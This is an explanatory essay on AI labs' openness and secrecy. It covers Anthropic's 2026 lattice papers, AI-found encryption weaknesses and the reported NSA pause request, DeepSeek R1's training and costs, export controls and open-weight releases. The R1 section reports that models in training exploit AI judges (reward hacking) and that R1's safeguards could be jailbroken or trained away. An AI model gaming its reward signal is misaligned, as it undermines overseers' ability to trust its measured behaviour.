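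When a lab doesn't report a model's size or how much data it was trained on, it is harder for outsiders to work out how much computing the training used. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so anyone can calculate that its training took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. OpenAI reported neither number for GPT-4. Epoch AI's database of AI models lists about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, but this is an estimate from indirect evidence, and Epoch marks such entries with a lower level of confidence.

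Neither source can show why a company withheld something. A lab may hide its training data to protect a method, to avoid copyright lawsuits or to keep the method from China, and it loses the same points on the index in each case. Openness also doesn't prove that a company is acting in the public interest. IBM, which scored 95 in 2025, sells to corporate customers who want to know where a model's data came from. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba give away model weights, but all three scored below average.

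### When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe examine whether the arguments that GPT-2's critics took from computer security hold for AI. They consider only whether publishing a finding increases or reduces deliberate misuse, and leave out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and outside scrutiny of labs. Publishing a finding could therefore increase misuse and still be worthwhile.

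A publication helps attackers only if they could not have obtained the knowledge otherwise and can apply it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose 100 groups want to misuse a technique. Ten could discover it themselves, and 60 could not apply it even with the paper. Publishing the paper helps the remaining 30. If the researchers also release working code that 40 of those 60 groups can run, they help 70.

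Defenders benefit from a publication if they learn something new from it, an effective defense exists, and they can get that defense to everyone who needs it. Software flaws often meet these conditions. A programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to users. The conditions are harder to meet in other fields. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only full remedy was to replace the locks. A published centrifuge design helps a country make a nuclear weapon but does not help its neighbors defend against one.

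Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are harder to change than code. They give the example of criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. That habit is useful, and nobody can patch it. Automatic detection is only a partial defense. Grover's developers found that after they filtered out the fake articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. A company screening calls for artificial voices might also have to monitor private conversations and accept false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would worsen security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security.

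They also reject the excuse that somebody else will publish the same finding soon. Any researcher could say this, so they want each to ask what the whole field should do. Anthropic faced a similar problem with its promise to pause development, but concluded that it could not act as if its competitors would pause too.

The security argument for secrecy fits model weights and ready-made tools better than the details OpenAI withheld about GPT-4. A fraudster gains nothing from a description of how to train a frontier model, because he cannot pay for the computing power. Those who could use the description, and might not work out the methods themselves, are mostly competing companies and wealthy states. The security case for keeping training methods secret is therefore mostly about denying them to a rival state.

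AI has also come to overlap more with computer security since 2020. In 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of the web, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* (2026). Another firm, Wiz, found the same flaws independently. PHP's developers issued emergency patches on 21 October, but attempts to exploit the flaws surged and some organizations took their sites offline. The older lessons from software apply to flaws like these, including the warning that others may find the same flaw. It is less clear how they apply to a weakness in encryption, because a replacement may exist but take years to install.

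### Anthropic's lattice papers

Public-key encryption lets two computers agree on a secret over a line that anyone can tap. Its security depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. RSA, which protects many websites, depends on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. A powerful enough quantum computer could factor them, so in 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued "post-quantum" standards designed to resist attacks by such a computer. Two of these, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

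On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results from unreleased Claude models. One contains a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA that is "asymptotically" faster than earlier methods, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). This means it is faster only when the keys are large enough. In an example with invented numbers, an old attack on a key of size n takes 2^n steps and a new one takes 2^(n/2 + 1000). The new attack is faster when n exceeds 2,000, but at n = 500 it takes 2^1250 steps and the old one takes 2^500.

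At the key sizes people use, Anthropic's method is far slower than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Three independent reviewers said the method would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains, NPR reported in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). Anthropic said the result still lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes the two standards efficient. The other three papers raised its confidence in lattices without that structure.

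The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, advised organizations to continue moving to the new standards, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026). But the panel expected researchers to improve the attack soon and asked NIST to standardize systems based on more varied mathematics, as Free Press Journal reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* (2026). The finding was therefore a good one to publish by Shevlane and Dafoe's test, because it gave defenders something to act on without helping attackers.

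Anthropic had sent drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government beforehand. Word of a discovery spread among researchers after a workshop at MIT in mid-November, and by the last weekend of the month people were speculating online that an AI company had broken modern encryption. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to people like him to reassure the public. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, was more sympathetic, telling NPR that only attacks with the best available tools could make people trust cryptography more.

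The papers also advertised Claude's mathematical ability without weakening Anthropic's technical lead, since the company published the mathematics but not the model. It had done the same in July, when it disclosed an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, that it had found with Claude Mythos Preview.

### The findings that nobody has published

Two days after Anthropic's release, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement about AI and encryption. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, said in a separate release that day that AI companies had told the government of new findings that weaken some encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The government did not name any company or algorithm.

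In the joint statement, the three bodies said recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Separately, the NSA called the discoveries, combined with quantum computing, a "significant threat" and told operators of military and intelligence systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. Robinson (2026), in *NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office say AI firms disclosed*, reports that Reuters could not reconcile the statements and got no answer from the government. Robinson suggests that both may be true, because a threat can be serious for long-lived secrets without being immediate or widespread.

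A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows when encrypted data is already at risk. Let x be the number of years a secret must last, y the years needed to replace the encryption, and z the years until someone can break it. If x + y is greater than z, an adversary who copies the encrypted data today will be able to read it while it still matters. If z is 15 and y is 4, a military secret that must last 25 years is already at risk, since 29 is more than 15, but a bank transaction that must stay private for one year is safe for now. The NSA addressed its release to people who keep secrets like the military one and warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later.

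Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists on 3 December that the encryption discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He said it was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's published research, but declined to name the algorithms. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

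Eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, backed the US government's guidance on upgrading encryption in a joint statement. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing and that "it's a big deal", according to Associated Press' *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Cloudflare moved its deadline for full post-quantum protection up from 2029 to the end of 2027.

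The public record thus establishes that AI companies found at least one real weakness and told the government about it, but only unofficial reports name the companies. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that the Financial Times attributed the warning to unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic, and that two people familiar with the disclosures told the newspaper the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the common form of RSA.

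Outside experts have tried to guess what the NSA has not disclosed. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography libraries of the Go programming language, reads the NSA's advice as a sign that 256-bit elliptic curves, another common basis for encryption, are much weaker than people believed. The NSA tells operators to remove several unapproved methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use, but it does not say that anyone has broken them. Even without details, such a warning gives hints to attackers as well as defenders.

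### The reported request to pause

The New York Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their research on cryptography. Any further work would go to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. Faisal describes the claim as resting on one outlet, but KIberblick's German account, *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (2026), says the Financial Times reported the same request. When both accounts appeared on 4 December, neither the NSA nor the two companies had confirmed or denied it, and nobody had established whether the labs had complied.

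OpenAI had reportedly imposed limits of its own. According to The Information, which reviewed an internal message, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's models on mathematical problems that could break encryption. He warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". OpenAI continued some of this work but told only those who needed to know about it, according to Free Press Journal. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed this report either.

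If the reports are accurate, security explains the labs' secrecy better here than it did with GPT-4. A company cannot easily sell a method of breaking encryption, and by keeping quiet it gives up the enormous publicity that announcing one would bring. The labs still have commercial motives for secrecy. They rely on encryption themselves, would not want customers or regulators to blame them for a crisis, and may want the NSA's goodwill. But these motives would apply even if the method gave a lab no advantage over competitors, whereas protecting such an advantage was the main reason to keep training details secret.

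The case for temporary secrecy is also stronger than it was for GPT-2, because a working attack published tomorrow would help attackers immediately but most defenders only after years. Organizations can defend themselves by changing their encryption, but the US government has given its agencies until 2030 to protect key exchange in their most important systems and until 2035 to finish the rest. Some hardware is difficult or impossible to update, and no later fix can protect messages that an adversary has already copied.

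Pausing research is harder to justify than delaying publication. If the labs stop looking for weaknesses, they will miss some that a foreign intelligence service may find, and designers will not learn which replacements withstand attack. The reported arrangement would let a small team continue, but outside cryptographers could not check its work. The review group wanted more openness about failures as well as successes, and urged labs to work with the wider cryptographic community.

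The NSA has a conflict of interest. It wants weaknesses fixed because it protects American systems, but it also has reason to keep some secret because it reads foreign communications. The New York Times reported that the agency had spent months testing encryption standards with AI and had closely guarded the results. There is no public evidence that it has exploited the new findings.

### The dispute of the 1970s

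The NSA had tried to restrain outside cryptographers before. Until the mid-1970s, governments did most serious work on codes in secret. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, and the following year three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised RSA. In July 1977, an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in a letter that papers at an upcoming conference might break arms export laws. The NSA said he had acted on his own. Hellman presented the work at the conference in place of his students after a Stanford lawyer warned that the university might be less able to protect them.

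The government also used secrecy orders, which forbid an inventor to disclose a patent application. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for an encryption device. The government withdrew the order within weeks, after protests. The same year, Justice Department lawyers advised that using export rules to make researchers get approval before publishing cryptographic research would violate the First Amendment.

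The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then sought an agreement. The American Council on Education convened a group of academics and officials, which recommended voluntary review in 1981. Researchers would send manuscripts to the NSA before publication but could refuse any changes it requested. Davida dissented because he thought even voluntary review would discourage research. The arrangement had no way to deal with people who ignored it. In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle, then at Xerox. John Gilmore, a programmer who had obtained a copy, posted it on the internet.

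Anthropic showed drafts of its lattice papers to the government before publishing them, much as researchers did under the voluntary review system of 1981. The reported request goes further because it would affect which questions researchers may investigate, whereas the 1981 review began only after they had written something.

A closer precedent comes from a company, IBM. In 1974 its researchers were designing the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for civilian use, when they discovered a powerful method of attack now known as differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the cipher against it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept the method secret, partly to preserve an American advantage in codebreaking, as Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994. Academic researchers found and published the method around 1990, about 16 years after IBM discovered it. Other secrets lasted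 a much shorter time. British government mathematicians had worked out the essentials of public-key cryptography by 1974, and academics independently reached the same ideas by 1977.

Secrecy protected IBM's customers because the company could fix the cipher before anybody used it. The undisclosed findings of 2026 concern algorithms already in use, and others may rediscover them sooner. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, while the agencies' migration deadlines are years away. A pause at OpenAI and Anthropic would not restrain a foreign lab, or a researcher who has downloaded a capable model and can post whatever they find with it.

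## The DeepSeek release of January 2025 and the responses to it

Keeping a method secret gives a lab an advantage only until its competitors find the method themselves. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, but published little about its training. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a reasoning model with similar scores, and explained most of its method. A week later Nvidia, which makes the chips most labs train on, lost more market value in a day than any company had before.

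Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, his hedge fund, which used AI to make trading decisions. According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which includes a translated interview with Liang from July 2024, the company had already cut the cost of running its models enough to set off a price war among Chinese developers. Specialists were familiar with its work long before most American investors had heard of it.

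### What DeepSeek released and what it kept

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in late December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. A small routing network sends each token to only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. This makes a large model cheaper to train and run. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out that Google used this "mixture of experts" design in 2020 and that many papers on it appeared during 2024, so the architecture was not a sudden breakthrough.

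R1 is V3's base model with further training in reasoning. DeepSeek released it under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the model. The company also explicitly allowed people to train other models on R1's outputs. V3 had come with DeepSeek's own stricter license, which banned some uses, including military ones, but the company moved later versions to the MIT license too. Alongside R1, DeepSeek gave away six smaller models that it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on R1's answers. Some of these run on a good laptop.

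DeepSeek described its architecture, training algorithm, reward rules and hardware in far more detail than OpenAI had given for any model since GPT-3. It did not release the training data, which helps explain its below-average score on the 2025 transparency index. In January it also did not disclose R1's cost.

DeepSeek did not release R1 in stages. A revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) acknowledged that users could trick the model into giving plans for making explosives and that further training could remove its safeguards. It rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

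### How R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for attempts that work. The researchers gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check, but didn't show it how to reason. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and result inside the right labels.

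For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and the training algorithm compared them with one another. It calculated each answer's "advantage" as

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r is the answer's own reward. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, with limits on how far a single step can move the model. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the comparison teaches the model nothing, so the questions have to be hard but not hopeless.

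Older methods trained a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how well each answer would score. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for that model, which saves a lot of memory and computing power. DeepSeek also avoided using an AI judge for these problems, because a model in training tends to find wrong answers that the judge scores highly.

R1-Zero went through 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or about 5.3 million answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew longer as training went on, and it began to check its work and go back over mistakes. But it also switched between English and Chinese in mid-thought and was hard to read, so DeepSeek built R1 itself in four stages:

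1. It trained the V3 base model on a few thousand examples of clear, conversational reasoning.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language. This made the reasoning easier to read at a slight cost in performance.
3. It had the resulting model answer many more questions, kept about 600,000 correct and readable answers, added about 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, and trained the base model on the whole set.
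4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. Here it did use AI judges, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model learned to exploit them.

In DeepSeek's tests, R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME, compared with 79.2 percent for OpenAI's o1. R1 scored lower than o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5 percent versus 75.7) and much lower on short factual questions (30.1 percent versus 47.0). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China.

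OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's reasoning examples, but DeepSeek denied it. Other labs soon obtained good results with DeepSeek's approach. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper for the journal *Nature*, cited these replications as a reason to think DeepSeek had no need to copy the examples.

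Ball (2025) argues in *What DeepSeek r1 Means* that once OpenAI had shown that long reasoning worked, capable researchers elsewhere could look for a way to produce it, and "discovery can be neither export controlled nor monopolized". OpenAI's secrecy about o1 delayed competitors by at most a few months.

### The training cost

DeepSeek's best-known figure is the $5.576 million it reported as the cost of training V3. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company calculated this by multiplying the hours it had used on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It used the same method for R1 but didn't release that figure until September 2025, when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed R1 paper.

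| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, longer inputs | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, final training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Example data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

Headlines in September said that R1 had cost $294,000, the sum of the three R1 rows. That is only 5 percent of the total, because R1 started from a base model that DeepSeek had already paid for.

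The chip-hours are more reliable than the dollar figure, and outsiders can check them. At six operations per parameter per token, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens require about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, each chip would have performed about 340 trillion operations a second. That is roughly a third of an H800's top speed at 16-bit precision, and a smaller fraction of its top speed at the 8-bit precision that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Skilled engineers reach such rates, so the claim is plausible without assuming hidden chips. The result was still impressive, since Meta reported about 30.8 million hours on a similar chip for the largest Llama 3.1 model, eleven times as many.

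DeepSeek said in the V3 report that its cost figure for the model left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of owning the hardware. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, the 2,048 chips in the V3 cluster would cost about $61 million. V3's final training also used outputs from an early R1 model, whose cost is not included in V3's total. Estimates that try to include more of these costs range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

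Many people nevertheless compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending on data centers. Mok objects in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* that this compares the rent for one training run with the price of buildings and chips that a company will use for years, including to serve its customers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic instead compared the figure with the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's final training run, which he put at a few tens of millions of dollars. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold a year, which would make V3 roughly what one should expect by the end of 2024. As a competitor, he had reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but his comparison is fairer because both figures are for training runs.

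### The market fall and the recovery

DeepSeek published V3's cost a month before the stock market fell on 27 January 2025, and released R1 a week before the fall. Investors reacted only after DeepSeek's app had reached first place in Apple's American App Store, which it did by 26 January. On the 27th, Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17 percent, erasing $589 billion of its value. The Nasdaq lost 3.1 percent, and Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each lost more than 10 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*.

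The sellers reasoned that if a good model needs far fewer chips, labs will buy fewer chips. In *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*, an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025) explain why the opposite could happen. Cheaper AI attracts more use, and total demand for chips grows if use rises by a larger factor than the cost falls. DeepSeek charged about one twenty-seventh as much for its reasoning model as OpenAI did for its own. If the computing needed for each answer had fallen by the same factor, chip demand would rise only if people asked for more than about 27 times as many answers. Part of the price difference may instead reflect a thinner profit margin, in which case use would not have to rise as much.

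Nvidia had an interest in the second view. On the day of the crash, it praised R1 as "an excellent AI advancement" and an example of a technique that uses more computing while a model answers, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025).

Nvidia's shares rose by about 9 percent the next day, recovering less than half of the loss. They set a new record in June 2025, and in July Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion. Tariffs and changes to export rules also moved the price during those months, so the recovery doesn't measure how investors' opinion of DeepSeek changed. Spending plans are better evidence. Meta and Microsoft defended their large data center budgets within days of the crash, and the biggest American companies later raised theirs.

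### Liang's reasons for openness

Liang had explained his open-source policy before R1 made him famous. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* quotes him arguing that OpenAI could not stop others from catching up by keeping its technology closed. He called open source "a cultural practice, rather than a business practice" and thought it would give a company soft power. In the July 2024 interview, he added that DeepSeek lost little by publishing, because its real advantage was a team that kept learning, and that researchers take pride in seeing others build on their work.

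Liang's reasons were partly commercial in a broad sense, because a good reputation attracts talented staff. He also wanted Chinese companies to contribute their own inventions instead of following American ones. In *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, the Washington think tank CSIS suggested that the Chinese government had probably coordinated R1's release with those of three other Chinese labs the same month, but it offered no evidence beyond the timing. Mok thought it unlikely that the state had planned DeepSeek's rise.

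Openness has another advantage during the chip shortage, though Liang did not mention it in these remarks. A company with few chips cannot serve users worldwide, but people who download its weights can run them on their own chips. The search company Perplexity ran R1 on servers in the United States and Europe, and Microsoft added it to its model catalog. R1 therefore reached users whom DeepSeek lacked the hardware to serve and who would not have sent their data to China.

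DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Half a year before DeepSeek became a symbol of efficiency, he also estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign labs to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training, and another factor of two to data. According to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng breaks his silence*, he still named access to computing power as the main gap between China and the United States in an investor talk that leaked in 2026.

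### What R1 showed about export controls

The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Within ten days of R1's release, American commentators were citing it to support opposite conclusions about that policy.

*DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (Brookings, 2025) argued that the controls had backfired. Scarcity forced Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods, while American labs with plenty of chips feel little pressure to use them well. Once China makes its own advanced chips, the paper argued, it will have the more efficient methods too. The paper also pointed to a black market in chips and to companies that rent computing power in other countries.

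In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that R1 made export controls on chips "even more existentially important". He thought DeepSeek's model was close to American models that were seven to ten months older. He expected that building AI that surpasses nearly all humans, perhaps by 2026 or 2027, would take millions of chips, and he wanted to keep China from getting that many. Ball and Winter-Levy also defended the controls, but for a different reason. Training one good model takes a few thousand chips, but serving it to millions of businesses, officials and soldiers takes far more, and in their view the controls exist to limit that wider use.

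High-Flyer began accumulating chips in 2021 and bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s. The 2022 rules later banned sales to China of the A100 and other chips that combined high computing speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which computes as fast as the banned H100 but exchanges data more slowly, and sold it to China legally until the US government extended the rules to cover it in October 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and R1 on 512. Nvidia confirmed that the chips had arrived before the restrictions took effect, according to The Decoder.

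V3 and R1 therefore show that the 2022 rules had a serious loophole. They provide almost no evidence about the stricter 2023 rules, because DeepSeek didn't need to get around those. They also refute the most ambitious hope for the policy, which Winter-Levy describes as preventing China from training any highly capable model.

DeepSeek's total stock of chips is much less certain. Mok reports that it had about 50,000 H800s as well as the A100s. Amodei gives the same total for chips of the H800's generation, but notes that it is unconfirmed and thinks some were very likely smuggled. US officials also suspected DeepSeek of holding banned H100s. If the figure of 50,000 is right, V3's cluster was only about 4 percent of the stock, and the story of a small lab succeeding through scarcity is much less convincing. If the figure is too high, DeepSeek's efficiency and Liang's complaint about the shortage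 are both more notable.

Some direct evidence supports the argument that scarcity leads to efficiency. DeepSeek put great effort into working around the delays that occur when chips exchange data, and the 2022 rules had slowed that exchange on the H800. Sheehan, who thinks the controls matter, also calls the efficiency a likely side effect of them. But the gain in efficiency can be smaller than the loss of chips. What a lab can train depends roughly on its number of chips multiplied by how efficiently it uses them. If controls left a lab with a tenth of the chips but made it three times as efficient, it would have only 30 percent of its former capacity. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American labs could apply them to much larger clusters. To show that the controls sped China up, Brookings would need evidence that the efficiency gain outweighed the loss of chips, and Liang's statements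 suggest that it did not.

Supporters of the controls make their case impossible to disprove if they treat a Chinese success as proof that the rules need tightening and a Chinese failure as proof that the rules work. Amodei at least made a prediction that events could contradict. The outcome so far is mixed. Liang still complained of the shortage in 2026, but open models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the best closed ones.

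Several of the people and organizations in this dispute had money at stake. Nvidia wanted to sell more chips. Controls on China hold back Anthropic's competitors, though Amodei also had a security argument, which he had made before R1 appeared. Brookings lists Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft among its donors and states that donors do not influence its authors' findings.

### What changed at American labs

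DeepSeek's effect on prices is hard to establish because only timing connects R1 to OpenAI's later price cuts. On 31 January OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, at $4.40 per million output tokens, 63 percent less than its predecessor but still twice DeepSeek's price for R1. The release also gave free ChatGPT users a reasoning model for the first time. But Sam Altman had announced on 17 January, before R1 came out, that o3-mini would follow in about two weeks. In June OpenAI cut the price of its larger o3 model by 80 percent and credited more efficient software. Prices had already been falling steeply since 2023, and Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February at its predecessor's price. Altman did write on the day of the market crash that OpenAI would "pull up some releases" in response to its new competitor, which is evidence that R1 affected the company's schedule.

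DeepSeek's influence is much clearer in OpenAI's decision to show users more of its models' reasoning. OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason, while R1 displayed all of its own. In a Reddit question session on 31 January, Altman promised a more detailed view and gave "credit to R1 for updating us". OpenAI introduced it a week later. The new display was still a summary, because OpenAI feared that competitors would train on the full text, and it already suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models.

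In the same session, somebody asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider releasing model weights and publishing more research. He replied that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and it was not the highest priority. The remark came eleven days after R1's release, in a discussion with many questions about DeepSeek, so the connection is hard to doubt. However, it did not commit OpenAI to any change.

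OpenAI responded to DeepSeek with open-weight models of its own. Sam Altman announced in March 2025 that the company would release one, then postponed it twice, the second time for more safety tests. On 5 August OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under a license almost as permissive as DeepSeek's. Both are mixture-of-experts models. The larger has 117 billion parameters and uses about 5 billion of them for each token. Before the release, OpenAI trained a version of the larger model for biological and cyber misuse, as an attacker might, and concluded that even this version did not reach the level it classes as high risk.

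Altman described the gpt-oss models as part of an AI system "created in the United States, based on democratic values". Later that month he told CNBC that without such a release, the world would have built mostly on Chinese open-source models. He said this had "loomed large" in the decision but was not the only factor. His statement links the release to Chinese competition in general, of which DeepSeek was the most prominent case.

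OpenAI released GPT-5, a stronger closed model, two days after gpt-oss, and it kept the training data for the open models private. Giving away a weaker model loses a lab some sales to customers who want something cheap, but DeepSeek and Alibaba already offered those customers free alternatives. OpenAI could serve the national aim, attract developers and keep charging for its best product, so we can infer little from its choice about which of these mattered most to it.

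### The AI Action Plan

Washington's first reaction was mild. President Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call" but also a positive development, because it might let American companies get the same results for less money. Officials acted sooner against the app than against the model. The House of Representatives told its offices not to use DeepSeek, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores in Italy after the country's privacy regulator began an inquiry, Mok reports. The worry about user data applied to the app, which stores that data in China, but not to running the weights on an American server.

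On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, with a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. The plan argued that start-ups can use open models without depending on a closed provider, that companies and agencies often cannot send sensitive data to closed providers, and that academic research needs open models. It added that open models could become global standards and therefore have "geostrategic value", so America should have leading ones "founded on American values". The plan let developers decide whether to release their models, and proposed indirect help, such as easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics.

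Trump ordered the plan on 23 January, four days before the market crash, so DeepSeek did not cause the plan as a whole. The section on open models does not name DeepSeek, and a US Commerce Department agency had already advised in 2024, under President Biden, against restricting open weights. But Ball, who joined the White House in April and helped to draft the plan, had made several of the section's arguments in his January article, including the needs of users with restricted data and the influence abroad that open models bring. The article called America's weakness in open-weight models the real strategic gap that R1 exposed. OpenAI also warned about DeepSeek in its submission to the officials preparing the plan.

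This is stronger evidence than timing alone, though it doesn't show that the section would have been missing without R1. The change in the security argument is clearer. In 2024, members of Congress backed the ENFORCE Act, a bill that could have let the Commerce Department block the release of frontier open-weight models. Ball recalls that it nearly became law as part of the annual defense bill. A year later, the White House presented the same kind of release as a way to compete with China.

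## Releasing or withholding model weights

The White House encouraged open-weight models in 2025 but let developers decide whether to release them. Training a leading model costs at least millions of dollars, so a company that gives one away usually expects something in return. The return it can expect depends on its market position and what else it sells.

### Why companies give models away

A good free model hurts the market leader most. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader sells $10 billion worth of model access a year and a smaller competitor sells $200 million. If a free model takes a tenth of each company's sales, the leader loses $1 billion and the smaller company loses $20 million. For the smaller company, releasing that model may be a cheap way to become known, get outside help with its software and force down the leader's prices. Its reasons for doing so weaken as it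 catches up, because it has more sales to lose.

A company can also give a model away to sell something else. People who run a model need computing power, and they can spend more on it when the model is free. Nvidia gives away its Nemotron models and sells the chips that run them. Alibaba gives away many of its Qwen models and rents out cloud computing.

Free models attract developers too. Programmers who build on a model write tools for it and report its faults, and if enough of them choose the same one, its maker gains influence over the standards everyone uses. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that such gains can lead a company to release too much, because other people are harmed by misuse. A closed lab may withhold too much, because withholding protects its subscription revenue and keeps its customers dependent, whether or not it makes anyone safer.

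A company can publish a model's weights and still sell access to it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. It offered online access immediately and published the weights eleven days later. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips. Most users will therefore pay a company to run the model, though other hosting companies can compete with Moonshot for these customers.

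### Why a release is permanent

A company can always publish its model weights later, but it cannot take them back once they are public. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. Within about a week somebody posted the weights on the internet forum 4chan, and Meta could not recover the copies.

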